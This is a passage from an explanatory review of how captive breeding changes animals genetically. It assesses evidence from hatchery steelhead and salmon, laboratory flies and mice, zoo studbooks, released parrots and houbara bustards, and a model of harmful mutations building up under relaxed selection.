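Blouin and colleagues cite studies that counted offspring twice, when they left for the sea and when they returned. The relative success of hatchery-born adults was much the same at both counts, so the deficit must arise before their young reach the ocean. Either the adults breed less well, or more of their young die in the stream.

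The Wilson River experiment supports the second possibility, because its fry did not depend on a parent's skill at spawning. Results for males suggest that breeding ability matters too. In 15 of the 21 comparisons of the sexes in the 2014 review, hatchery males did worse relative to wild males than hatchery females did relative to wild females. One likely reason is that the hatchery males' fathers did not have to compete for mates.

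In other species, age at return seems to affect breeding success. Broodstock pairs of Chinook salmon from the Wenatchee River in Washington that produced many returning sons tended to produce sons that came back young and small, and these did poorly on the spawning grounds. At Johnson Creek in Idaho, nearly four times as many hatchery as wild Chinook males returned at age three in the one year with data. *Reduced fitness of Atlantic salmon released in the wild after one generation* attributes much of the lower success of hatchery fish on the Malbaie River in Quebec to their return after a single winter at sea. Good feeding can make a fish mature early without any genetic change, so early return is at best ambiguous evidence of adaptation.

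### Gene activity

Researchers can also look for the targets of selection by measuring which genes are active in the offspring. In *A single generation of domestication heritably alters the expression of hundreds of genes*, Christie, Marine and colleagues (2016) bred Hood River steelhead that had returned from the sea. They raised all the young in the same hatchery, froze them as they finished absorbing their yolk, and measured their RNA, the working copies that cells make from active genes. They found that 723 genes differed in activity between the young of two hatchery-born parents and the young of two wild parents.

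Any two groups of unrelated families will differ in some genes, so the researchers used the two mixed crosses, which have equal amounts of hatchery ancestry, as a control. These two crosses differed from each other in an average of 51 genes, compared with 477 for the unmixed crosses when the numbers of fish were the same.

Christie and colleagues reported in March 2026 that 385 genes differed in activity between the unmixed Siletz River crosses, but only 5 between the mixed ones. In both rivers, most of the genes that differed were more active in the young of hatchery-born parents (458 of 723 in the Hood River fish and 290 of 385 in the Siletz fish).

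Another check in the same paper makes the contrast between 385 and 5 less convincing than it looks. The researchers randomly split the young from the unmixed crosses into two groups 1,000 times and counted the genes that differed between the groups each time. Slightly fewer than 5% of the splits gave 385 or more. Many genes rise and fall in activity together, so a chance difference between a few families can show up in hundreds of genes at once. The Siletz result alone is therefore fairly weak evidence. It matters mostly because it agrees with the Hood River result, which came from different fish in a different river.

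To check whether genetic drift had separated hatchery fish from wild fish in the Hood River, the researchers also compared the groups' DNA sequences using F_ST, which measures how much two groups differ in the frequencies of their gene variants. F_ST was about 0.009 between the unmixed crosses and almost exactly the same between the mixed ones. If drift were responsible, the unmixed crosses should have differed more. Christie and colleagues conclude in the 2016 paper that selection, not drift, caused the differences in gene activity.

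The same figures also mean that the two groups' DNA had barely diverged. When Oregon State University announced the 2016 study, it described the fish as different "at the DNA level" and said the findings essentially closed the case. The announcement overstated the results, because the experiment measured gene activity and found no unusual difference in the gene sequences.

In the Hood River fish, genes involved in wound healing, immunity and metabolism were more common on the list than chance would predict. The researchers suggest from this that the fish were adapting to crowding. In the same announcement, Blouin described a hatchery as "a concrete box with 50,000 other fish all crowded together". The parents in the experiment had shared their last tank with thousands of others, at about one fish for every 7 to 11 litres of water. Fish kept this densely bite each other, wear down their fins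 and catch diseases easily.

The Siletz list includes genes for growth, development, behaviour, immunity and metabolism, which fits the growth hypothesis but would also fit many others. Christie and colleagues compared it with the lists from five similar studies and found only five genes in common, though they note that several of those studies published incomplete lists. About 69% of the functional categories matched, but categories such as "cellular metabolic process" are so broad that a match is weak evidence of similar genetic changes.

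These results don't measure fitness, and nobody has shown that a fish with the hatchery pattern of gene activity survives better in a tank or worse in a river. The researchers froze the young before they had eaten or competed for space, and high activity in an immune gene could help a fish, harm it or do neither. Christie and colleagues mention another possible explanation for the surplus of highly active genes, a stress response that persists across generations, which would be an inherited injury rather than an adaptation.

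Such a response would presumably depend on epigenetic marks. The 2026 paper cites two studies of these marks in hatchery-reared coho salmon. In 2017 Le Luyer and colleagues found that hatchery rearing altered the marks in similar ways in fish from two rivers, without any matching genetic difference between hatchery and wild fish. In 2022 Leitwein and colleagues found strong differences in gene activity between hatchery and wild adults, but these were only weakly associated with methylation, one type of epigenetic mark.

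The coho in both studies had been through a hatchery themselves, so the studies show that captivity leaves marks on the fish that experience it, but not that their offspring inherit those marks. The crosses on the Hood and Siletz rivers are evidence against marks that only mothers pass on, but not against marks that both parents pass on. Christie and colleagues point out that how quickly a wild population can lose its hatchery ancestry may depend on how fish inherit the change.

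### Results from other rivers

If captivity changes salmon this quickly, the effect should appear wherever biologists have counted offspring. The 2014 review collected 51 estimates from six programmes that bred from local fish, and hatchery fish averaged half the reproductive success of wild fish. The table gives the review's overall figure for each programme.

| Programme | Species | Wild fish in the broodstock | Relative success |
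|---|---|---|---|
| Hood River, Oregon | Steelhead | All, for the fish counted here | 0.74 to 0.85 |
| Umpqua River, Oregon | Coho | 50% | 0.64 |
| Johnson Creek, Idaho | Chinook | 98% | 0.63 |
| Malbaie River, Quebec | Atlantic salmon | Nearly all | 0.49 |
| Wenatchee River, Washington | Chinook | 30% | 0.45 |
| Little Sheep Creek, Oregon | Steelhead | 10% | 0.38 |

Every figure is below 1, and the lowest comes from the programme with the most hatchery ancestry. The other figures do not follow ancestry closely. The Malbaie fish had almost entirely wild parents but did worse than the Umpqua fish, half of whose parents came from a hatchery.

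The Johnson Creek result is in dispute. The original study, *Supportive breeding boosts natural population abundance with minimal negative impacts on fitness*, is large, with 13 years of data and 7,481 genotyped fish. Apart from one result for males, it found no significant difference in reproductive success between hatchery and wild Chinook. Programmes like this one, which use local wild broodstock, are the best case for hatcheries, so a finding of minimal harm would matter.

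Much of the disagreement is about which fish to count. The main analysis included only parents with at least one returning offspring, which excludes most salmon. If hatchery fish are more likely than wild fish to have no returning offspring, excluding those fish makes the two groups look more alike. The 2014 review used figures from the study's supplement that include every adult, and these give the 0.63 in the table.

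Small samples are the other problem. The Johnson Creek researchers acknowledge that in some years they could have detected only a deficit of 50% or more. In the 2014 review's simulations, with 50 returning fish and a true relative success of 0.8, the estimate for a single year could easily fall anywhere from 0.5 to 1.3. Even with 400 fish, a study would have little chance of detecting a 10% deficit, and half of the 51 estimates came from fewer than 250 adults. Finding no significant difference in studies of this size is very weak evidence that hatchery fish are as good as wild ones.

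The review's average combines inherited deficits with those that rearing causes, so a relative success of 0.5 does not mean that captivity has halved the genetic quality of the fish. On the Wenatchee, for example, hatchery Chinook tended to spawn lower in the river, where both hatchery and wild fish reproduced less successfully. If they settled there because of where staff had reared and released them, their wild-born young would not necessarily spawn there too.

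Only comparisons between hatchery fish of different ancestry can separate genetic effects from the effects of hatchery rearing, and their results are mixed. On the Hood River, having one hatchery-born parent cut a fish's reproductive success by nearly half. The Umpqua coho and Wenatchee Chinook studies used similar designs and found no significant effect of the parents' origin. These two studies don't rule out a modest genetic effect, but they make it hard to apply the Hood River figures to salmon in general.

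The evidence is better for steelhead. In *Broodstock History Strongly Influences Natural Spawning Success in Hatchery Steelhead*, Ford, Murdoch and colleagues (2016) studied 6,200 potential parents and 5,497 of their juvenile offspring in the Wenatchee River. Hatchery fish with two hatchery-born parents had less than 20% of the spawning success of wild-born fish. Hatchery females with two wild-born parents did at least as well as wild-born females, so a year in the hatchery did them no measurable harm. Hatchery males with two wild-born parents had 26% to 93% of the success of wild-born males.

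Two rivers now show a steep drop in steelhead whose parents had also been through a hatchery. The difference between species might be real. Steelhead hatcheries compress two years of growth into one, which Blouin and colleagues suggest may make selection for fast growth especially intense. But so few rivers have been studied that the difference could equally be due to how particular hatcheries operate.

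Growth alone also does not easily explain the results for the Umpqua coho. Staff released some of them as unfed fry, before they had experienced pellets or a crowded rearing tank. The females had a relative success of 0.84, which was not significantly different from 1, but the males had a relative success of 0.62, which was significantly below 1. Something other than life in a tank must have affected the males, possibly the lack of competition for mates when staff pair the parents.

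Captive-bred Atlantic salmon also reproduce less successfully than wild fish, though the evidence on causes is less precise. For the Malbaie River, *Reduced fitness of Atlantic salmon released in the wild after one generation* reports a relative reproductive success of 0.55, slightly above the figure in the review, which averages the years differently. Fish released as fry did better than those released when ready to migrate, so more time in the hatchery did more harm. In a 2020 pedigree study of a river system where captive-bred salmon had escaped or been released over several decades, O'Sullivan and colleagues found that captive-bred fish had on average 36% of the lifetime reproductive success of wild-bred fish. The population was less productive in years when captive-bred fish made up more of the spawners, which suggests that they were also taking up places that wild fish could have used.

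### Egg size and farmed salmon

Egg size is the trait with the clearest reason to change in captivity. A female salmon can put her resources into many small eggs or fewer large ones. Fry from large eggs start life bigger, which should help them in a stream. In a hatchery, where most fry survive anyway, a female with many small eggs should leave more young.

Frankham cites two 2003 papers in which Heath and colleagues reported this change in a Canadian hatchery stock of Chinook. They also reported that stocking with these fish had reduced egg size, and so fitness, in wild populations. Other biologists challenged the claim in *Science* later the same year. Egg size also depends on a mother's size and how well she has fed, so a decline need not be genetic, and wild populations can change for reasons unrelated to stocking. Five years later, Araki listed egg size among the traits that might lower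 fitness, but said nobody had shown that any of them caused the decline in fitness on the Hood River. The mechanism is plausible, but the case is too contested to serve as a standard example of adaptation to captivity.

Salmon farmers keep fish for their whole lives and deliberately breed from those with commercially useful traits. Frankham reports that farmed salmon had 16% of the fitness of wild fish in one study and 2% to 4% in another. He also cites hatchery stocks that were not bred for such traits, but whose lifetime success in the wild was still only 5% to 15% of that of wild fish. The imported winter-run steelhead on the Hood River fall in the same range.

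The overlap suggests that, given enough generations, a hatchery can unintentionally do nearly as much damage as a farm does through deliberate breeding. It is not proof, because both farmed salmon and old hatchery stocks often descend from fish of other rivers. Some of their failure may come from having ancestors that were never suited to the test river.

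## Laboratory, zoo and reintroduced populations

In laboratory studies, researchers can test captive animals side by side with wild ones caught where the captive stock came from, so foreign ancestry is less of a problem. In *Modeling problems in conservation genetics using captive Drosophila populations*, Frankham and Loebel (1992) compared a large population of fruit flies kept in captivity for 12 months, about eight generations, with flies recently caught in the same locality. The captive flies scored twice as high as the wild ones on an index of how well flies reproduce in competition with others.

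### Flies, rats, butterflies and mice

Over longer periods the gains slow down. In *Dynamics of genetic adaptation to captivity*, large fly populations made a quarter of their eventual gain within 6 generations, half within 15, three quarters within 31 and 95% within 67. The curve levels off at 3.38 times the founders' fitness. This formula reproduces those figures closely:

W(t) = 1 + 2.38 × (1 − e^(−0.045t))

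W(t) is fitness in captivity after t generations, relative to the founders. The formula gives 1.7 after 8 generations, a little below the doubling that Frankham and Loebel measured, and 3.3 after 84 generations, compared with the tripling that Frankham reports. At first, each generation adds about a tenth of the founders' fitness, but by the fiftieth it adds only about a hundredth. If a flock or herd followed the same curve, a ten-generation programme would allow more than a third of the eventual change.

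Captive flies, like hatchery steelhead, do much worse outside captivity. *Rapid genetic deterioration in captive populations* showed this for flies by testing them under simulated wild conditions.

Mammals can also change a great deal in captivity. Frankham describes a colony of wild brown rats that King studied for 25 generations and reported on in 1939. By the end, the rats' age at first breeding had fallen by 55%, and they stayed fertile more than twice as long and had almost three times as many litters. The share of sterile females fell from 35% to zero. The rats had also become more docile, and the females were much better mothers.

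With 35% of females sterile, fertile females leave 54% more young on average than females overall. If inherited fearfulness caused much of the sterility, selection for calm rats would have been very strong. But better food or more skilful handling could also explain differences between early and late generations.

The largest gain Frankham cites is in the large white butterfly, in which a stock kept in captivity for 100 to 150 generations had about 13 times the fecundity of a new wild strain. Some of that gap may exist because wild butterflies are reluctant to lay in a cage, rather than because they can make fewer eggs. If the captive stock had inherited a greater readiness to lay there, that would still be adaptation to captivity.

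The rat and butterfly figures do not measure performance in the wild. Insects bred for pest control provide some evidence on that, because people release them outdoors. Frankham cites a 1980 report by Myers and Sabath that these programmes succeeded less often the longer their stock had been in captivity. That fits the salmon pattern, although older stocks may also have differed from newer ones in other ways.

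Among mammal experiments, the white-footed mouse experiment in *Evolution of Peromyscus leucopus Mice in Response to a Captive Environment* is better designed than King's. The researchers started six populations from the same 20 wild-caught mice, so differences between the populations could not come from differences in where their founders were caught. They bred two populations to keep as much genetic diversity as possible, two to reduce repetitive behaviours that they took as a sign of poor adaptation to captivity, and two at random. Having two populations under each breeding rule helps to separate the rule's effects from those of genetic drift.

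The evidence of adaptation in these mice makes it more likely that selection caused at least part of the improvement in King's rats. It does not show how well either species would have done outdoors.

### Survival of young in zoos

Zoo populations are usually much smaller than laboratory ones, and their keepers try to prevent genetic change. In *Offspring survival changes over generations of captive breeding*, Farquharson, Hogg and Grueber (2021) looked for such change in the studbooks of 12 mammal and 3 reptile species. They recorded whether each of 37,484 animals with known parents survived to its species' breeding age.

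They counted wild-born animals as generation 0 and gave each captive-born animal the average generation of its parents plus one. Their statistical model accounted for inbreeding, the parents' ages, the region and the year of birth. Including the year helps to separate the effects of adaptation from those of better husbandry.

Across all 15 species, the number of captive generations had no clear overall effect on the survival of young. But an increase of one standard deviation in a young animal's inbreeding lowered its odds of survival by about 15%, and the effect was negative in every species.

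The species differed widely, which the overall result does not show. Farquharson and colleagues estimated a trend for each of the 15 species but did not classify them all as improved, declined or unchanged. The table lists the five they gave as examples of strong trends.

| Species | Animals analysed | Mothers' captive generations (average) | Mothers' captive generations (maximum) | Survival of young as generations increase |
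|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wolf | 958 | 3.0 | 6.1 | Rises |
| African wild dog | 5,391 | 2.2 | 6.6 | Rises |
| Western swamp tortoise | 581 | 0.2 | 1.0 | Rises |
| Black-and-white ruffed lemur | 3,516 | 2.4 | 6.0 | Falls |
| Tasmanian devil | 1,111 | 1.3 | 5.4 | Falls |

The tortoise's rise cannot be adaptation built up over many generations, because no mother in the data was more than one generation from the wild. It is a difference between wild-born and captive-born parents, and the captive-born parents may simply have been more used to their surroundings.

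The falls are not clear evidence against adaptation either. Survival is only one part of fitness, and a female that has more young may leave more descendants even if each is less likely to survive. New harmful mutations or the mothers' condition could also lower survival. The study did not identify a cause for any of the trends.

The researchers repeated the analysis without young that had a wild-born parent, to separate the shock of the first captive generation from later change. The trend in survival across mothers' generations then became slightly negative in every species. They therefore expect survival to decline slightly over later generations of captive-born mothers. That seems too strong, because the average trend could easily be zero, and models of this kind pull the estimates for separate species towards the average when the data contain little evidence of a difference.

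In every species except the European mink, the average mother was less than three generations from the wild. According to the curve above, flies would have made only about an eighth of their eventual gain after three generations. The lack of an overall trend in zoos is therefore compatible with the fly results, especially since the flies' gain was in total reproduction, not just survival.

Other evidence shows that captive populations often fail to improve. Farquharson and colleagues cite their 2018 meta-analysis, in which captive-born animals reproduced less successfully in captivity than wild-born ones. This is the opposite of the steelhead result, though many of the studies covered only the first generation. *Demographic and genetic factors in the recovery or demise*, a study of 15 species of Hawaiian tree snail, reports that fecundity fell over the generations in captivity and that some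 populations died out. The 31-population analysis of zoo and conservation breeding found widespread adaptation, but it estimated the genetic part of fitness, and worse conditions or new mutations can cancel a genetic gain.

### Changes in body and behaviour

In *The phenotypic costs of captivity*, Crates, Stojanovic and Heinsohn (2023) review differences in bodies and behaviour that may harm captive-bred animals after release, and stress that many of these differences remain poorly understood. The Australian National University's announcement of the review, *Study shows the cost of captivity* (2022), gives the examples of fish that grow into different shapes in aquariums, butterflies that do not migrate after release, and lions with weaker jaws.

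The announcement attributes the lions' jaws to soft food, an explanation that requires no genetic change. Similarly, *Long-term impacts of captivity on skull morphology and endocranial volume* reports shorter, wider skulls in a captive-bred carnivorous marsupial, and lists diet and restricted movement among the possible reasons. It calls the consequences for released animals "much more speculative".

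An experiment with wild boar shows how much a skeleton can change within one lifetime. Researchers raised piglets from a genetically uniform population from the age of six months to two years, some in a stall of 100 square metres and others in an enclosure of 3,000. *Morphofunctional effects of captivity on the microanatomy of the talus bone* (Ocaña, Cucchi and colleagues, 2026) compared an ankle bone from 21 of these animals with the same bone from 20 free-living boar. The captive animals had denser bone with a tighter internal lattice. They had not yet produced a new generation, so selection cannot have caused the difference. However, only five of the free-living boar came from the same population as the piglets, so the best-matched comparison is small.

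#### Wing shape in orange-bellied parrots

The orange-bellied parrot breeds at a single site in Tasmania and winters on the Australian mainland, so it crosses the sea twice a year. Conservationists have bred it in captivity since 1986. Science for Saving Species' 2021 fact sheet *Saving the orange-bellied parrot* reports measurements of 147 captive-born and 54 wild-born birds. The captive-born adults had shorter outer flight feathers and longer inner ones, a wing shape less suited to fast, long-distance flight.

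Stojanovic (2023), in *Altered wing phenotypes of captive-bred migratory birds lower post-release fitness*, tested whether the difference affects survival. He measured 78 captive-bred juveniles before release and recorded which came back from their first migration. Birds with the wild wing shape, in which one outer feather was about a millimetre longer, survived at 2.7 times the rate of birds with the captive shape.

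All 78 parrots came from captivity, so the result does not depend on comparing captive-bred birds with wild ones. The result is much better evidence of harm than a difference in wing measurements alone. But whatever made a feather short may also have weakened the bird in other ways, so the short feather may not explain the whole gap.

The university's *Birth in captivity has lasting impact for native birds survival* states that it is not yet known whether genes or the captive environment cause the wing change. Stojanovic reports that the change in this species does not depend on how many generations a bird's family has spent in captivity, which is evidence against slow, cumulative adaptation. He also found altered wings in 4 of the 16 bird species he studied in museum collections.

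The fact sheet also reports that body mass did not change over the captive generations in 374 of these parrots, so weighing the birds alone would not have revealed the change in their wings. It gives breeding success in the wild as 64% for wild-bred pairs and 26% for pairs with a captive-bred female, but only two pairs consisted entirely of wild-bred birds, too few to support much of a conclusion.

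#### Behaviour in oldfield mice

In *Effects of Captivity on Response to a Novel Environment*, McPhee (2003) tested oldfield mice from Ocala National Forest in Florida as part of a larger study of how they respond to predators. She used three captive populations, 35, 14 and 2 generations removed from the wild, and a group of newly caught mice. She put about 30 mice from each group, one at a time, into an unfamiliar tank with a burrow at one end and filmed each mouse for five minutes.

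The 35-generation mice explored less than the 14-generation mice and spent more time in the burrow, although captivity might be expected to make mice bolder. This behaviour might help them in a forest with owls and snakes. Some behaviours also became more variable over the generations, which McPhee suggests may reflect weaker selection in captivity.

A genetic difference is plausible, but the experiment did not show that selection caused one. Each population descended from a different group of founders, which might have behaved differently from the start. The 35-generation mice were also highly inbred, with an average inbreeding coefficient of 0.58, compared with 0.17 in the 14-generation mice. And they came from a different breeding centre, although their last generation grew up at the same zoo as the others.

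McPhee suggests releasing oldfield mice before they have spent 14 generations in captivity. This is a reasonable precaution, but the figure is not a biological threshold. She studied no population between 14 and 35 generations, and mice from the population with 14 generations in captivity already explored less than those from the population with 2.

The skulls of captive oldfield mice had changed too. In *Morphological Change in Wild and Captive Oldfield Mice*, McPhee (2004) reports that the differences were larger after more generations in captivity but did not progress steadily in one direction. She attributes them to relaxed selection and differences among the founders. Consistent selection for a shape that suits captivity would probably have produced a more regular pattern.

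### Several changes at once in Pacific pocket mice

Following the same families over several generations avoids the problem of different founders, but it may not reveal the cause of a change. The Pacific pocket mouse is an endangered Californian rodent whose breeding programme began in 2012. In *Captivity drives multi-generational shifts in the gut microbiome*, Williams, Williams and colleagues (2026) analysed bacteria in droppings from wild mice, from the captive population's founders during their first year, and from the next four generations. They also compared the weight and breeding readiness of six generations of captive mice with those of wild mice.

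The mix of gut bacteria changed with each generation until the third, and the third and fourth did not differ significantly. Weight settled at about the same time. The founders became heavier in captivity than wild mice, but by the third generation the average was close to the wild level again. The males' readiness to breed also moved towards the wild level. The females' appeared to do the same, but that trend was not statistically significant.

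Selection could explain this. There were few founders and little breeding in the early generations, so the few mice that did breed may have passed on variants that helped them cope with captivity. But their young, unlike the founders, were born in captivity and raised on its food, and their mothers' condition may have improved. Williams and colleagues say they cannot separate genetic from environmental effects.

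The gut bacteria might have affected breeding, or stress might have affected both. Certain bacteria predicted which mice would breed in their first season, but those bacteria did not change significantly over the generations. The overall change in gut bacteria therefore does not obviously explain the recovery in breeding.

Captive flies overtook their wild relatives, whereas the pocket mice only returned to roughly the wild level. The mice's change looks more like recovery from the disruption of capture than adaptation to captivity, though breeding readiness is a much cruder measure than the number of offspring. A common-garden experiment could test for a genetic change by comparing young from recently caught families with young from families that have been in captivity longer.

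### Why slow-breeding species are hard to study

Pocket mice can pass through several generations within a research project, but large mammals cannot. An elephant programme that began in 1973 would be only about two generations old today. The black lion tamarin, a small Brazilian monkey, breeds much faster. Its captive population was also founded in 1973 and had reached its ninth generation by 2020.

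Zoo populations can be very small. Javarotti, Ayala-Burbano and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic monitoring in ex situ populations of the endangered primate Leontopithecus chrysopygus*, count 61 captive tamarins in 2020, of which only 10 were breeding, including 2 from the wild. If illness or a bad transfer stops one pair from breeding, a large part of the next generation is never born. With an effective size of 10, the population would also lose 5% of its genetic variation per generation, so drift could easily hide a response to selection or be mistaken for one.

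Family history causes another problem. *Integrating evolution in the management of captive zoo populations* notes that zoos have to keep many large mammals in small numbers, and that a single founder often has a disproportionate share of the descendants. If that founder was unusually calm, calmness could become common even if calm animals had no advantage. Pedigree analysis can help, and Sauve (2022), in *Improving species conservation plans under IUCN's One Plan Approach*, recommends quantitative genetics for this purpose. But it works best with many relatives in different conditions, which a species with ten breeding animals lacks.

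Biologists can often do little more than see how captive-bred animals fare after release, but releases fail for many reasons. McPhee describes African wild dogs that could not catch prey, golden lion tamarins that could not find their way around or recognise natural foods, and thick-billed parrots that did not flock properly, even though parrots had raised them and staff had trained them before release. Animals learn many of these skills, so genetic change is only one possible explanation. Poor habitat, hunting and disease can also make a release fail, however well suited the animals are.

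### Comparing captive-bred and wild animals after release

Older surveys compared whole release projects and found that projects that moved wild animals succeeded more often than those that used captive-bred ones. Frankham cites three such surveys. Griffith and colleagues (1989) found success rates of 75% for wild stock and 38% for captive-bred stock, Wolf and colleagues (1996) found 71% and 50%, and Fischer and Lindenmayer (2000) found 31% and 13%. The rates in the last survey are low partly because 47% of all outcomes were unknown.

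All three differences are in the same direction, but they are weak evidence about genetics. A species with enough wild animals to move is usually in less danger than one that survives mainly in captivity, and may have better habitat to be released into. Conservationists may also turn to captive breeding only after easier methods have failed. Frankham himself treats genetic adaptation as one of several possible reasons for failed releases.

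Comparing the survival of individual animals in the same region is more informative. *Conservation and Captive Breeding of the Asian Houbara Bustard (Chlamydotis macqueenii)* (Al-Khalaifah and Al-Nasser, 2026) cites such a comparison from Uzbekistan for the Asian houbara, a desert bustard that falconers hunt. Released juveniles survived until late autumn almost as well as wild ones, but only 23% of the captive-bred birds survived beyond their first full migration, compared with 37% of the wild birds. The timing suggests a particular difficulty with migration or wintering rather than general weakness from the day of release.

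Houbara breeding programmes are perhaps the closest equivalent among birds to salmon hatcheries. Centres produce tens of thousands of Asian houbara a year, mostly by artificial insemination, and release many of them. A wild male attracts females by raising his neck plumes and running about a display ground. Artificial insemination removes the need for this display, and the breeding birds must be docile enough to handle. Observers have also seen captive-bred houbara approach vehicles and people, which puts the birds at risk because people hunt them.

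Captive breeding has improved, but much of the improvement may be technical. In the Saudi houbara programme, fertility rose from 69.5% in 1992 to 90% in 1998, and the share of eggs that hatched rose from 53.7% to 75%. Houbara take one to three years to mature, so six years allow for only a few generations. Better insemination and incubation are more likely than evolution to explain most of the gain.

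The breeding records in *Reproductive performance in houbara bustard* provide more direct evidence. Males whose families had been in captivity for more generations produced more sperm, and more of it was motile. Females from such families laid more eggs because they produced more clutches in a season. Artificial insemination could well favour males with plentiful sperm, although the programme tries to limit this by equalising family sizes. The study does not separate adaptation from the direct effects of growing up in captivity.

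The poorer survival after migration may also have other causes. Captive-reared birds have no parents to learn from, and some releases use birds whose ancestors came from elsewhere or did not migrate. Al-Khalaifah and Al-Nasser want programmes to measure how much of a bird's ability to avoid predators is inherited and how much is learned, but they note that little data from releases is public. A large centre has enough birds to run a test like the one on the Hood River. It could take young from families that have been in captivity for two generations and for ten, raise them in the same pens, release them together and compare how many survive to breed.

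## Relaxed selection and the build-up of harmful mutations

Relaxed selection alone could make houbara from families with ten generations in captivity survive less well than those from families with two, even if their ancestors had never adapted to captivity. Food, veterinary care and safety from predators let more carriers of harmful variants breed, so the harmful variants that mutation adds in every generation become more common.

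### Lynch and O'Hely's model

Lynch and O’Hely (2001), in *Captive breeding and the genetic fitness of natural populations*, calculated how much harm this could do to a wild population that receives captive-bred animals, as many salmon rivers do. They assume that every harmful variant has the same small effect and that the effects multiply. An animal with k harmful variants then has these fitnesses:

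in the wild: (1 − s)ᵏ

in captivity: (1 − θs)ᵏ

Here s is the fraction by which one harmful variant reduces fitness in the wild, and θ (theta) is the fraction of that reduction that remains in captivity. A θ of 1 means captivity offers no protection, and a θ of 0 means harmful variants don't affect fitness there.

Each generation has four steps. First, each animal gains an average of U new harmful mutations. Lynch and O'Hely estimate that U is between 0.1 and 1, and probably close to 1 in vertebrates. The animals then mate at random within their own population. Next, selection removes some carriers, but it is weaker in captivity than in the wild. Finally, keepers release captive-born animals into the wild and may catch wild ones for breeding.

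In a wild population that receives no captive animals, mutation and selection balance when the average animal carries U/s harmful variants. With U at 1 and s at 0.025, that is 40 variants per animal. Average fitness is then e^(−U), or 37% of the fitness of an imaginary animal with none. It doesn't depend on s because milder variants persist longer and become proportionally more common.

If captivity removes selection completely, a variant faces selection only while its carriers live in the wild. Lynch and O'Hely write ω (omega) for the fraction of generations that a gene spends there. The average number of harmful variants rises from U/s to about U/(ωs), and the wild population eventually loses this share of its fitness:

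L = 1 − e^(−U(1−ω)/ω)

They call L the supplementation load. If half of the breeders in each population come from the other, ω is 0.5, and when U is 1, L is 63%. The table applies their formulas to other arrangements, again with U at 1 and with populations large enough that drift doesn't matter.

| Captive breeders born in captivity | Wild breeders born in the wild | Eventual loss, no selection in captivity | Eventual loss, selection half as strong in captivity |
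|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% | 5% |
| None | 50% | 39% | 20% |
| Half | 90% | 18% | 9% |
| Half | 50% | 63% | 32% |
| All | 90% | 100% | 56% |
| All | 50% | 100% | 62% |

A closed captive stock under no selection accumulates harmful variants without limit, and even slight gene flow from it eventually ruins the wild population. Breeding only from wild-caught parents, the usual advice to hatcheries, helps less than one might expect. If half the fish spawning in the river come from the hatchery, the loss is 39%, because many variants escape selection every other generation. Limiting the number of captive-bred fish that spawn in the wild helps more.

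Small populations fare worse, because harmful variants can drift until every animal has them. If the total effective size is a few hundred or less, the captive stock is closed and there is no selection in captivity, the permanent loss of fitness can exceed 0.5% per generation. Equalising family sizes, which many zoos do to preserve genetic variation, also removes all selection between families.

Domestication selection adds to the load if some of the variants are useful in captivity. In the model, such a variant takes over when its benefit in captivity, multiplied by the time spent there, exceeds its harm in the wild, multiplied by the time spent there. This can happen in populations of any size, and selection cannot bring back the original variant once it has disappeared.

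Continued stocking can hide the effects of harmful mutations, because managers would still see plenty of animals until the releases stopped. Lynch and O'Hely suggest that in many vertebrates a pair with ample room can raise about four young to adulthood. The pair needs two to replace itself, so a mutation load above 50% would leave the wild population unable to sustain itself.

### How fast the load builds up

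If each variant reduces fitness in the wild by 5%, the wild population typically reaches half of its eventual load within 10 to 20 generations and 90% in about four times as long. Recovery after the releases end can take several dozen generations. With equal exchange and a 2.5% reduction per variant, fitness would take more than 80 generations to return to 90% of its original level, which is over three centuries for steelhead.

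Christie and colleagues judged relaxed selection too slow to explain a decline in steelhead after one generation, and the model supports this. With one new harmful variant per fish, each reducing fitness by 5%, a generation without selection would lower fitness in the river by about 5%. The Hood River's first-generation hatchery fish were about 15% less fit, and having one hatchery-born parent then led to a further reduction of nearly half in reproductive success. Selection in a river may also keep the fish suited to changing water temperatures, for example, so one generation without it might lower fitness by somewhat more than 5%. Even so, relaxed selection would not have made the fish better broodstock.

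### Flies and mice under relaxed selection

Testing the rate of decline the model predicts requires a population in which researchers have removed most selection. In 1997 Shabalina and colleagues equalised family sizes in fruit flies, which lost between 0.2% and 2% of their fitness per generation, according to a later review by Lynch. In 1999 Bryant and Reed reported that captive houseflies also lost fitness under relaxed selection. A loss of 2% per generation is serious for a zoo population, but at 0.2%, a population with one generation a year would take more than a century to lose 20%.

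These experiments are difficult because laboratory conditions also change over time. In *An estimate of fitness reduction from mutation accumulation in a mammal*, Chebib, Jonas and colleagues (2024) addressed this with frozen embryos. They started 55 lines of mice from one pair of an already inbred strain, mated brothers with sisters for 21 generations and chose the next parents at random. In lines this small, chance outweighs all but strong selection. When the lines reached generation 16, the researchers thawed embryos from near the start of the experiment and bred 20 control lines from them, so that they could compare old and new genomes in the same building in the same months.

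Litter size rose by 13.5% over the experiment, although mutations were accumulating. However, litters were 3.6% smaller than those of the controls, so better conditions had raised litter size by more than the genetic loss had reduced it. The difference from the controls amounts to a loss of 0.22% per generation, with a statistical uncertainty ranging from a loss of about 0.7% per generation to no loss.

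The mouse result is far below the 5% per generation in the steelhead calculation. It does not contradict the model's final loads, which do not depend on how much each variant reduces fitness, but it could mean that the load builds up much more slowly. If U is 1 and each variant reduces fitness by only 0.22%, a population with equal exchange would need more than 400 generations to reach half its final load, compared with 19 if each variant reduces fitness by 5%.

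The mice lived in clean cages with unlimited food, so the experiment did not measure how much the same mutations would harm mice in the wild. Chebib and colleagues note that mutations had larger effects under stress in some studies and smaller effects in others. Litter size also reflects only part of what a wild mouse needs to do. The experiment is good evidence that a mouse colony declines slowly while it is protected, but much weaker evidence about how it would do after release.

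### Captivity can also remove harmful variants

A small captive population may lose some of its harmful variants through inbreeding, because animals that inherit two copies of one often die or fail to breed. Biologists call this purging. *Genetic purging in captive endangered ungulates with extremely low effective population sizes* argues that animals should keep part of this benefit after release, because most harmful mutations are harmful everywhere.

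Purging cannot act on weaknesses that captivity never exposes. The same paper gives the example of fruit flies kept in stable laboratory conditions, where inbreeding did not purge variants that reduced resistance to heat shock. Purging also works much better on variants with large effects than on the mild ones in Lynch and O'Hely's model. A captive herd could therefore lose its worst genetic diseases while slowly becoming less hardy.

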